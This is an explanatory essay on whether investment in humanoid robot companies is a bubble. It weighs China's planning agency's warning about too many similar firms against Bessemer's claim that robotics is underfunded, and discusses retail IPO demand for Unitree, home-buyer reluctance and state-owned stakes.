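In November 2025 China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, warned of a possible bubble in humanoids. Xinhua's *China to promote sound, orderly development of embodied intelligence industry* (2025) reports that the agency's spokeswoman, Li Chao, said China had more than 150 humanoid companies, over half of them startups or newcomers from other industries. She also said that neither the technology nor the ways of making money from it were mature. She was mainly concerned about duplication, and Fortune's *China warns of bubble risks in booming humanoid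 robots arena* (2025) reports that the agency feared a flood of very similar robots would squeeze out real research. The agency planned rules on which companies could enter the industry and how failing ones would leave it.

A rough calculation supports the concern. China Daily reports that market researchers expect China's AI-driven robot industry to be worth about 100 billion yuan by 2030. If 150 companies shared that equally, each would have annual sales of about 670 million yuan, or 40 percent of what Unitree sold in 2025. Some will sell far more, so many of the others will probably fail or merge. Investors seem to have understood the warning this way, since shares in UBTECH, one of the largest makers, rose more than 4 percent the next day.

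Bessemer denies that there is a bubble and argues that robotics receives too little money. It counts 745 software companies that raised more than $30 million over five years and only 42 robotics companies, although it considers the market for robotics 30 times larger. This argument depends on when robots will be able to do most physical work. If they can't until the 2040s, most of that market is out of reach for a fund that has to return its investors' money within about ten years.

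Bessemer's own report gives reasons for caution. The firm expects general software for robots to pay off only from 2028, admits that some valuations are stretched, and does not believe that 50 companies can succeed. Philipp Wu, a founder it interviewed, thinks general-purpose robotics is "still five-plus years out", but another founder, Brad Porter, thinks the breakthrough will come sooner than most people realize.

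The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. The commission objected to too many companies making the same robot, and Bessemer also expects most companies to lose. An industry can have too little money for research while investors overpay for its most famous companies. Useful robots could still arrive in 2035 even if the share prices of 2026 were a bubble.

### Where the public comes in

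Ordinary people affect humanoid companies most directly by buying their shares. In Unitree's Shanghai IPO, individual investors placed 9.8 million orders, totalling 5,526 times the number of shares available to them, according to The Business Times' *Unitree’s Shanghai IPO 5,526 times subscribed by retail buyers* (2026).

Anyone who received the standard lot of 500 shares had a paper profit of nearly 475,000 yuan when trading opened, so applying made sense even for someone who thought humanoids were useless but expected other people to want the shares. The demand for shares therefore doesn't show that millions of people expect robots soon. Yunji, which makes delivery robots for hotels, attracted about 260,000 applicants in October 2025. A year later, its shares were 72 percent below their original price. To connect such purchases with expectations, researchers would have to ask applicants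 when they think useful robots will arrive and how long they plan to hold the shares.

Buyers of home robots have had less influence so far because most humanoids go to businesses, laboratories and schools. Home buyers will matter more if companies need household sales to justify their valuations. 1X began taking orders for Neo in late 2025, at a price that most Americans in Altman Solon's survey were unwilling to pay. If that reluctance lasts, a robot could arrive on schedule and still earn too little for its investors.

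Workers and unions could delay revenue in a similar way, by negotiating limits on where employers use robots or by demanding that people stay nearby. Investors who expect this would value the companies less. This is plausible, but there is no good evidence that it has changed the price of a humanoid company. A banker whom Reuters quoted on the 2026 slowdown asked instead what the robots are for, and whether they work in factories or only dance. Artem Sokolov, the founder of Humanoid, does treat public trust as a condition for success, and wants to earn it in factories before selling to homes.

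Some people also have money in humanoids without having chosen to invest. Investment arms of Chinese state-owned companies bought shares in Unitree before it listed, and a state-backed AI fund reportedly owns part of AgiBot. If the robots come ten years late, the Chinese public will bear part of the loss, regardless of when they expected the robots to arrive.
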